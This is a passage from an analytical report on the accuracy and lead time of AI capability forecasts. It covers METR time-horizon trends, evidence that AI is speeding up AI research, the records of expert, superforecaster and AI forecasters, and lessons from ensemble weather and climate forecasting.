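Cotra's January 2026 forecast can be scored the same way. Its median time horizon for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. In March, after the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

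If growth continues at one doubling every 3.6 months, the 40 hours of 20 November will become about 52 by 31 December. The January median would then be 1.1 doublings too low, and the March guess that replaced it would be at least 0.9 too high. The January forecast was better than Cotra thought in March. Its percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings, which gives about a one in ten chance of 52 hours or more.

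The January median has a skill of about 0.89 against a forecast of "no change", but only about 0.35 against a forecast of 20 hours, which is somewhat more than extending the trend since 2019 would have given. Most of the forecast's apparent success therefore came from assuming that growth would continue, and the rest came from Cotra's decision to raise the median in case growth had sped up.

### The argument that growth was flattening

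In February 2026, critics of METR's trend fitted an S-shaped curve to its data and concluded that growth was already flattening.

An S-shaped logistic curve rises fastest at half its final height and then flattens. At the beginning of February, METR's highest published time-horizon estimate was about six and a half hours, for GPT-5.2. If growth in hours had already begun to flatten, the ceiling could be no higher than about 13 hours. Later that month, METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which is currently 12 hours, close to that ceiling. This alone did not refute the critics, because the lower bound of its uncertainty interval is 5.3 hours. A time horizon of a work week is about three times the ceiling and much harder to reconcile with their curve.

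METR has a more general objection to such fits. The left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data produce wildly different ceilings. The arithmetic supports this. If y is the current level and K the ceiling, a logistic curve lies below the matching exponential by

−log2(1 − y/K)

doublings. At a tenth of the ceiling the shortfall is 0.15 doublings, and at half the ceiling it is one doubling. METR's estimate for a single recent model has a random error of about half a doubling, so a forecaster would barely notice the bend before growth was halfway to its ceiling.

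The later data rule out a ceiling near 13 hours but, by the same arithmetic, not one of 400 hours, which would have produced almost exactly the growth that METR has observed so far. A planner who relies on exponential growth over the next three doublings assumes there is no such ceiling.

### Abilities that the trend does not measure

A forecaster can extend a trend only for an ability that somebody already measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on both areas, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. The paper found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that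 measure, so it could easily have missed a change.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index. Newsroom America reported that models in METR's November update also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

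A forecast can be accurate despite such gaps. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, at different levels. If AI is always three doublings behind on some kind of work, and each doubling takes four months, the forecaster can correct for the gap by adding a year to the date the trend gives.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is much larger and is growing. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI, Naam compared the length of real tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time with the length implied by general capability scores. The implied length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, or 5.0 to 5.4 doublings. For the best models as of 1 September 2026, the capability scores implied 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures were about 12 and 9 minutes.

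At four months per doubling, a constant gap of five doublings would delay the forecast date by 20 months. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly than the trend from June to October. If real work does have a longer doubling time, no fixed delay would correct the forecast. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence for a growth rate, and Naam inferred the METR side of the comparison from other tests. The objection is most serious for dangers that require long, messy work. It matters less for cyberattacks, where the attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked.

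Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no unit of AI capability represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on its scale, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. The METR time horizon grows exponentially and Epoch AI's index grows linearly, yet the two describe much the same progress. Forecasters can use either scale to predict when a model will cross a threshold, because converting between them does not change the date. But a claim that progress has become twice as fast can be true on one scale and false on another.

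### When the growth rate itself changes

The most worrying source of such a change is AI that speeds up AI research. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the most detailed attempt to measure this effect. Over eleven weeks of work, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, growth was 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

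That interval does not include uncertainty from the choice of method. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered whether the lower figure arose because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

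The cause is less certain than the speed-up. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report.

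dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the public part of the data also fits a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR rejects the idea that a jump alone explains the data. Missing a jump makes every later forecast wrong by the same amount, while missing a faster rate makes the error grow every month.

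METR's own time horizons show little sign that the pace of growth has doubled. A change in doubling time from about four months to 3.6 makes growth only about 1.1 times as fast. The time horizons cover public models from several companies, so an acceleration inside one company could fail to show up in them. The two measures also use different scales.

Evidence from Google DeepMind is also mixed. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. But in an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.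 Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps build its successors. An executive's remark about causes is weaker evidence than a measured rate, and the two may describe different models because Google released new ones in between.

### What acceleration does to lead time

If a forecaster extrapolates a trend with a doubling time of T months, and growth immediately becomes a times as fast, the forecast will be too low by (a − 1) × L/T doublings after L months. A forecast of "no change" will be too low by a × L/T doublings. As in the seven-month example at the beginning, extrapolating the old trend is therefore more accurate than predicting "no change" at every lead time, however sharp the acceleration.

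A fixed reference error, like that of climatology in weather forecasting, gives a more useful answer. The table uses one doubling as the reference error and starts with the earlier invented error budget, which gave a skill horizon of 11 months. It then adds the error from an unexpected acceleration, assuming that the doubling time was four months before the acceleration.

| Speed-up | Basis | Added error per month (doublings) | Skill horizon |
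|---|---|---|---|
| none | original budget | 0 | 11 months |
| 1.1 | lowest estimate in METR's alternative analyses | 0.03 | 10 months |
| 1.4 | models from all developers | 0.10 | 6 months |
| 1.63 | dprkay's reading | 0.16 | 5 months |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 0.23 | 3 months |
| 2.9 | highest estimate in METR's alternative analyses | 0.48 | 2 months |

Using METR's main estimate would shorten the skill horizon from 11 months to about 3. Nearly all of this loss comes from the growth rate, because the skill horizon would be only about 4 months even if the forecaster could measure today's best model perfectly.

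These figures assume that growth speeds up once and then stays constant. If better models keep making research faster, growth may keep accelerating. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

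If capability initially doubles every four months and the pace of doubling itself doubles smoothly over each year, a forecast that extends the starting pace will be 0.3 doublings too low after 6 months, 1.3 after 12 and 7.0 after 24. The 6-month error is smaller than the random error in measuring one model, so the forecast would look accurate for half a year before it failed badly.

This kind of growth would also undermine the error budget's assumption that a starting error stays the same size. If a more capable model speeds up the research that produces the next one, a forecaster who underestimates today's model also underestimates the coming growth rate, so the starting error grows with time. Better evaluations would then improve both short-range and long-range forecasts, although each further improvement would add less lead time than the budget suggests. The public data are too noisy to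 show whether AI progress already behaves this way.

Forecasters can limit the error an acceleration causes by noticing it early, but detection is unreliable. The method used to detect accelerations in Epoch AI's index also reported them in artificial data that contained none, 38 percent of the time on average and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the conditions. At the average rate, if a real acceleration occurred in 10 of 100 periods and the method caught every one, it would also raise about 34 false alarms, so fewer than one in four of its detections would be correct.

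A higher alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but would miss real changes. On the historical data, the method estimated the 2024 acceleration at 1.95 times, just below the researchers' threshold of 2, so the alarm would not have gone off.

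## The record of expert, superforecaster and AI forecasts

Forecasters have to choose which trend to extend and judge how long it will last. For a dangerous capability that nobody has measured yet, there may be no trend to extend, so the forecast has to rest on judgement. Researchers have scored such judgements for decades on political questions, and more recently on AI.

### Accuracy and lead time outside AI

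The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s and found that their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years ahead. How fast accuracy falls depends on the subject. In a 2023 paper, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders, at lead times of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster on borders, where expertise gave no advantage at short range.

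*The knowability of the future* (PNAS, October 2026), a much larger study by Michael Gilead's group at Tel Aviv University, covers about a million resolved questions from four platforms where people bet on future events or estimate their probability. Lead times ranged from hours to years. The forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70 percent probability happened about 70 percent of the time. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), this was already true a quarter of the way through a question's life. Accuracy kept rising after that, mainly because forecasters got better at separating events that would happen from those that would not.

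Good calibration doesn't guarantee skill. The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + p(1 − p)

A forecaster who always states the base rate, p, scores exactly p(1 − p). Beating that reference takes resolution, which measures how far the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 10 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 10 percent chance is perfectly calibrated and has no skill. Another gives 40 percent to 20 events, of which 8 happen, and 2.5 percent to the other 80, of which 2 happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a skill score of 0.25. As lead time grows, a sensible forecaster's probabilities move towards the base rate, so calibration can stay good while skill falls to zero.

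The PNAS result also can't be converted into a skill horizon in months, because a quarter of the way through, a month-long question has about three weeks left and a four-year question has three years. People also ask different questions at long range. On the forecasting site Metaculus, questions that stay open for longer have tended to receive more accurate forecasts, even though forecasts on any one question usually improve as its end approaches. The record is thinner still for forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes a study commissioned on such forecasts, whose results were difficult to learn from, partly because many old forecasts were imprecise.

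Gilead's group found that the platforms overestimated the probability of events in technology. Most forecasts of AI progress have erred the other way.

### Early forecasts of AI progress

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, asked professional forecasters to predict the best AI test scores of June 2022, only ten months ahead. They expected 12.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the result was 50.3 percent. On MMLU they expected 57.1 percent and the result was 67.5 percent.

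In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked subject experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records of forecasting geopolitical questions, when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster expected 2035, and the median expert expected 2030. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

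### Forecasts one year ahead

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the scores AI systems would reach by the end of 2025. Epoch AI scored the 421 responses, and Cotra's ranked third. Most respondents worked in AI or had studied it, usually for five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

On a test of open-ended machine-learning research, the median forecast was 1.1 and the actual score was 1.13, where 1 is the level of human experts. The table covers the other four tests. Its last column shows the progress forecasters expected divided by the progress that occurred, with scores converted to log-odds as in the S-shaped curves in earlier sections.

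| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Expected progress as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 52% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 207% |

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The starting scores for mathematics and software include o3's results, so some respondents worked from lower figures. The forecasts were too low on three tests and far too high on one. The largest underestimate was on the test closest to a dangerous capability. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts and found two likely causes. Some respondents reasoned from how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend in scores.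 Others expected developers to avoid reporting high scores because they would attract scrutiny.

### Biological and cyber thresholds

Respondents to the same survey predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings during 2025. OpenAI rated each kind of risk low, medium, high or critical.

| Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | yes |
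| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, from medium to high | 30% | yes |

The average Brier score of these three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. Three questions is a very small sample, and the third accounts for almost all of the score. Under OpenAI's rules, a model would reach the high rating if it helped an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known one. Many respondents thought new threats would be hard for a model to develop, and Epoch AI agrees. But they also doubted that models would help beginners much, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met that second condition within the year.

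Specialists made a bigger mistake on a similar question. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, biology experts and superforecasters estimated when an AI system would match a team of leading virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but o3 had done it by April 2025.

That error mattered because the experts had tied their estimates of danger to the same threshold. They put the yearly chance of a human-caused pandemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent once AI matched the virologists. A government that accepted both judgements would have planned for the higher risk in the 2030s, even though by the experts' own reasoning the risk was already that high. Poor measurement was partly to blame, since forecasters who don't know what current models can do start with an initial-condition error of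 several years.

### Expected and actual waiting times

Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared how several groups of forecasters did over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

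Many of the comparisons come from a Forecasting Research Institute panel that Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, joined in August 2025. Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 percent for the end of 2026, higher than most panellists' forecasts. The best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026. Todd's forecast of 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, for the end of 2026 was also well above average, but the score was already 53 percent at the end of 2025.

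Who makes a forecast can affect its accuracy more than how far ahead they make it. Respondents to AI Digest's survey predicted a FrontierMath score of 40 percent a year ahead and were almost exactly right. Eight months later, most of the panel predicted a score below 40 percent for a date one year after the survey's target date.

Some forecasts give a date or can be converted into one. The next table compares the expected wait with the actual wait.

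| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Expected ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a major open mathematical problem | about 30 years | 21 months | 17 |
| Superforecasters, 2022: Olympiad gold | 13 years | 3 years | 4 |
| Experts, 2022: Olympiad gold | 8 years | 3 years | 3 |
| Todd, August 2025: about 94% on FrontierMath | over 4 years | 13 months | 4 |
| Most of the panel, August 2025: 80 percent time horizon of 3 hours | 16 months | 8 months | 2 |

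The first row comes from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers. The example of a major open problem was a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and helped find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November. Other forecasters also expected a longer wait. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2033 among 14 forecasters, although it also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which adds to the wait.

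Forecasters also underestimated AI at short lead times. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The first solution came within months. A Brier score of 0.90 on one question is weak evidence of poor skill, since events with a 5 percent chance sometimes happen. But the researchers, Metaculus and Todd had all underestimated AI progress too.

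The table overstates the general forecasting error because it includes only events that have happened. If AI reaches some other milestone ten years later than forecasters expect, the table cannot include that error yet. The forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro avoid this bias because the panel chose the date in advance, but they were still far too low.

### Forecasts that were accurate or too fast

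A 2016 survey asked AI researchers for forecasts about 32 specific milestones. Seven years later, AI had still not reached some of them, such as folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that, overall, the forecasts had neither underestimated nor exaggerated progress.

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted chatbots that would write out their reasoning and then develop into agents. It also predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 operations. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, judges that the scenario's technical forecasts held up over five years but that most of its political and cultural ones did not, such as those of a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided between ideological groups.

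Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*, which predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a self-assessment, estimates that measurable progress that year was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. This figure averages the predictions within categories first, because nearly half of them concerned computing power. A simple average over all the predictions gives 75 percent. Todd cites a later estimate of 70 to 90 percent from the same group.

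At 65 percent of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario places 12 months ahead takes 18 months to arrive, and one placed 24 months ahead takes 37. A developer who relied on the scenario would have prepared too soon, which has drawbacks, but the safeguards would at least be ready.

The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about ten points too high, but OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The published curve for the 80 percent time horizon was about two doublings too high by the end of 2025, but it contained an error, and the real time horizon kept pace with the corrected curve. The scenario also predicted that models would be able to give terrorists substantial help with biological weapons. The forecasters themselves rate that prediction as on track because both OpenAI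 and Anthropic raised their biological risk levels in 2025.

Public statements by prominent people have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger lists five settled forecasts, and only the one about Olympiad gold came true. Elon Musk had said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton had expected it to replace radiologists by 2021. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are probably more extreme than what company leaders usually say, so its record doesn't contradict Todd's more favourable assessment.

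### Why so many forecasts were too low

Forecasters may share a tendency to be cautious about predicting change. Superforecasters do well in politics partly because they assume that most things will stay roughly as they are, which is usually right. In AI, forecasting no change works poorly, and so does expecting fast growth to slow down soon. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives the assumptions behind the 2022 tournament forecasts. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6 to 11 percent a year, while Epoch AI's range was 34 to 91 percent. They expected algorithms to improve by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 a year, compared with Epoch AI's 1.6 to 4.5.

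The gap between the superforecasters' assumptions and Epoch AI's widens quickly with lead time. Over three years, the top of the superforecasters' ranges for spending and algorithmic efficiency implies a combined 5-fold increase, while the bottom of Epoch AI's ranges implies a 10-fold increase. The superforecasters would have underestimated most AI milestones even if they had known exactly which resources each one needed.

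The record is also less conclusive than it looks, because many forecasts shared an assumption and dozens of misses may therefore amount to one or two independent mistakes. Suppose that forecasters give each of ten test scores a 20 percent chance of exceeding some level. If the scores were independent, the chance that all ten would exceed it would be one in ten million. If all ten depended on the same growth rate, the chance could be as high as 20 percent. Todd attributes many of the misses to this kind of shared uncertainty. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so Todd placed many forecasts halfway between the fast and slow trends. That was reasonable at the time, but nearly all of those forecasts were too low because the fast trend continued.

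Badly chosen questions are a second possible explanation. A test score cannot exceed 100 percent, and people often misjudge how fast it will rise. Todd admits he treated a rise from 10 to 12 percent as equivalent to a rise from 2 to 4, when on a steady trend the equivalent would have been 10 to 20. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) adds that precise questions about AI take a lot of work to write. One remedy is to combine several overlapping questions into an index, but this takes even more work, and some important concepts are still hard to define. Poor questions can explain large errors in either direction, but not why most of the errors were underestimates.

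Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly, a field where methods that work everywhere else seem to fail, but also reports that some experts see no problem. AI Digest's survey suggests that the problem is narrower. Its respondents came close on most of the scores they could extrapolate from earlier results, so AI isn't generally unpredictable a year ahead. Their worst errors were on thresholds without a long series of past measurements, such as solving a Millennium Problem or matching a team of virologists. Many dangerous capabilities are of this kind, so a good record on test scores gives little reason to trust forecasts of them.

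The survey's forecasts for cybersecurity and autonomy, and the biological prediction in *AI 2027*, show that forecasters sometimes anticipate thresholds of this kind. These forecasters expected fast progress in general, which may have compensated for the lack of data. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same expectation would have led them to predict the thresholds too early.

### AI systems as forecasters

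AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about politics, economics and current events. Metaculus regularly runs a contest between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant, though individual professionals still took the top four places (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had also found probable parity in July on its own test, ForecastBench.

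AI overtaking the best human forecasters was itself a milestone that forecasters predicted well. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extended the trend in scores had long expected it to happen in 2026 or 2027.

Some of the AI systems' success may depend on human forecasts, because many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and a model can do well on them by repeating the market price. *The copier line* examined 423,396 forecasts on such questions and found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market price. None scored significantly better after correction for the number of tests. One model's forecasts were almost identical to the prices it had seen. Most questions about dangerous capabilities have no market price for a model to copy.

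Most of the evidence also concerns short lead times. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the average question resolved 38 days after the forecast. Parity at that lead time may not hold for forecasts made a year or more ahead, which is how long a developer needs to build some safeguards.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. GPT-5.4, one of the newer models, chose the right technical approach from four options 79 percent of the time. But it was right only 49 percent of the time about whether an advance would happen by a given date, less than the 57 percent it would have scored by always answering "no".

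All six models also predicted dates that were too late on average, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months. But the date questions covered only advances that had happened by March 2026, and GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025. Any date it gave after March 2026 was certain to be too late. A well-calibrated forecaster would also have predicted dates that were too late on average in this test, so the size of the error is weak evidence of how GPT-5.4 would do on a fair sample.

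AI forecasters can also cheaply answer thousands of conditional questions, such as how likely a capability is if a government restricts training. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now studying the problem with the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they can observe outcomes with and without the change.

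## Ensembles of forecasts

Metaculus scores its professionals and bots as teams because combining the members' forecasts cancels some of their errors. Weather services also combine forecasts, and they use the disagreement within an ensemble to estimate how wrong the forecast is likely to be on a particular day.

Weather forecasters begin with their best estimate of the atmosphere's current state and make slightly different versions of it, all consistent with the measurements, given their likely errors. They also vary the model, usually by adding small random changes to how it treats processes such as cloud formation, which no model represents exactly. Each version produces a forecast, called a member. If 36 of 51 members show a storm over a city on Saturday, forecasters can put the chance of a storm at 71 percent. Buizza and colleagues say that ensembles have made it easier to find predictable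 signals at long lead times, and that reliable ensembles give forecasters a sound way to judge when to trust a long-range forecast.

### Reliability and spread

An ensemble is reliable if its probabilities are well calibrated. Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues (2017) add that in a reliable ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more member.

That description leads to a simple test. If the M members and the real outcome are independent draws from one distribution with variance V, the average of the members has an expected squared error of

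V + V/M

The first term comes from the outcome and the second from the average. With 51 members, the second term is 2 percent of the first, so the typical error of the average should roughly equal the standard deviation of the members, which meteorologists call the spread. The comparison has to cover many starting dates, because a single error can be large or small by luck. Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues (2018), in *Flow-Dependent Reliability*, found that ECMWF's forecasts of large-scale midlatitude flow largely pass this test out to at least 10 days.

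An ensemble is under-dispersed if its spread is smaller than its typical error, which makes its forecasts overconfident. If the spread is half the typical error and the errors follow a normal distribution, a range meant to contain the outcome 95 percent of the time contains it only 67 percent of the time.

*Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) shows that an unreliable ensemble can still pass the test, for example when errors in different situations offset each other. An ensemble might have a spread of 2 degrees every day, while its typical error is 1 degree on calm days and 2.6 on stormy ones. If half the days are stormy, spread and error match on average, but the forecasts are overconfident on stormy days, when people most need a warning. The paper finds that unreliable ensembles can also pass other standard checks.

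### Combining different climate models

Ensemble members that come from one model share its faults. Climate scientists therefore compare models from many research groups in a project called CMIP. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used to treat each model as an independent and equally valid estimate, an approach called "model democracy". This gave reasonable results as long as the models' range agreed with other evidence.

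The latest generation of models, CMIP6, did not agree. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and a major review found that it was very likely between 2.2 and 4.9°C. But 18 percent of CMIP6 models had a sensitivity above 5°C, according to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022). These "hot" models reproduced past temperatures poorly. A plain average of all the models gave 0.2 to 0.7°C more warming in 2100 than the IPCC's own assessment, which gave more weight to models that matched the historical record. *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*, urged other researchers to follow the IPCC's approach.

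Adding more models with the same fault would not have corrected the average. The correction required evidence from outside the ensemble. Researchers can approximately reproduce the IPCC's temperatures by keeping only models whose short-term response to carbon dioxide falls within a range supported by other evidence, but this discards 40 percent of the models. The hot models are still useful for studying unlikely but severe outcomes.

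Climate researchers can also keep every model in an ensemble by asking what happens at 2°C of warming and, separately, when the world will reach it. An AI developer could likewise design safeguards for models with a METR time horizon of 100 hours and separately forecast when models will reach it. Disagreement about how fast the time horizon grows would then affect when the safeguards must be ready, but not how they are designed.

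### Counterparts in AI forecasting

Forecasters of AI can build ensembles in at least four ways.

| Weather or climate ensemble | AI counterpart | Uncertainty in the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Runs from almost identical starting states | Training runs with different seeds | Chance in training |
| Starting states consistent with the measurements | Test results recalculated with resampled tasks | Choice of test tasks |
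| Variations of the model | Trend lines of different shapes | Future course of growth |
| Models from different research groups | Groups of human or AI forecasters | Differences in method and judgement |

The spread of each type of ensemble reflects one source of uncertainty and leaves out the others. In most of the seed experiments, average scores hardly changed from run to run. An ensemble of seeds would therefore give a narrow range for the next model's average score, even if the developer had badly misjudged the effect of a new training method.

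METR calculates the interval around each time horizon by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of tasks at random from the existing ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the time horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. The interval has usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, and further for recent models.

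Every member of this ensemble uses the same human timings and the same kinds of task, so the interval leaves out any error in them. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's 228 tasks belong to only 79 families, and that tasks within a family tend to give similar results. Resampling the tasks as if they were unrelated would therefore make the interval too narrow.

### Four curves through the same data

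The choice of trend shape matters most at long lead times. Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes to METR's results with a Bayesian model, which gives a probability distribution for every quantity it estimates. A task's difficulty in the model depends on how long the task takes people, plus a random amount, because some tasks are unusually hard for their length. The four shapes are curves of AI ability over time. The linear curve means the time horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic curve accelerates, the power-law curve can accelerate or slow down, and the saturating curve levels off.

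All four curves fit the data about equally well, but they give very different dates for long time horizons. The table shows when three of them reach time horizons of one month and 125 years. Moss links the 125-year horizon to the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding. The saturating curve almost never reaches either horizon.

| Curve | One month: average date | 95% interval | 125 years: average date | 95% interval |
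|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Power-law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |

The average dates for the linear and quadratic curves are 10 months apart at the one-month threshold and 31 months apart at the 125-year threshold. A forecaster who gives the three curves in the table equal weight gets a standard deviation of about 17 months for the 125-year date, compared with 7 months for the linear curve alone. Differences between the curves account for a little under half of the variance in the one-month date and about three fifths in the 125-year date. A forecaster who also gives the saturating curve equal weight gets a roughly one in four chance that AI never reaches either threshold.

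Forecasters have to set the weights from their own beliefs, because the data do not support any one curve over the others. Someone convinced that growth is accelerating might split the weight between the quadratic and power-law curves, as Moss does in one example. The average date for 125 years is then about March 2030, more than two years earlier than the linear curve gives.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that if the data went back to 2019, the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit best. Moss then added the older models and found that the four curves still fitted about equally well, though none followed a bend in the trend around 2024. Moss warned that all the intervals are too narrow, because the model treats the human timings as exact.

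A close fit to past data is a poor guide to which curve will forecast well. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) proposed an S-shaped curve, but METR's later estimates were about three times its ceiling. On the data available in February, the S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favoured the S-curve because Ge, Bastani and Bastani had chosen its parameters to minimise this error, while METR fits its line on a logarithmic scale.

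Ge and colleagues proposed a second forecasting model, in which an AI model's basic ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve and are multiplied together. Its forecasts stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. An ensemble of these two forecasts, issued in February, would have had a small spread for the first five months, and readers could not have inferred the later disagreement from that spread.

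### Correlated errors

How much averaging helps depends on how similar the members' errors are. If M forecasts are unbiased and equally accurate, each with error variance s², and every pair of errors has correlation r, their average has an error variance of

s² × (r + (1 − r)/M)

Only the second term shrinks as the ensemble grows. The table gives the error variance of the average as a percentage of the variance of a single forecast.

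| Correlation of errors | 3 members | 10 members | 30 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 28% | 23% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 64% | 61% | 60% |

If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of thirty members still has 61 percent of the error variance of a single member, and adding more members could lower that only to 60 percent. A bias shared by all the members would add to the error, and averaging would not reduce it.

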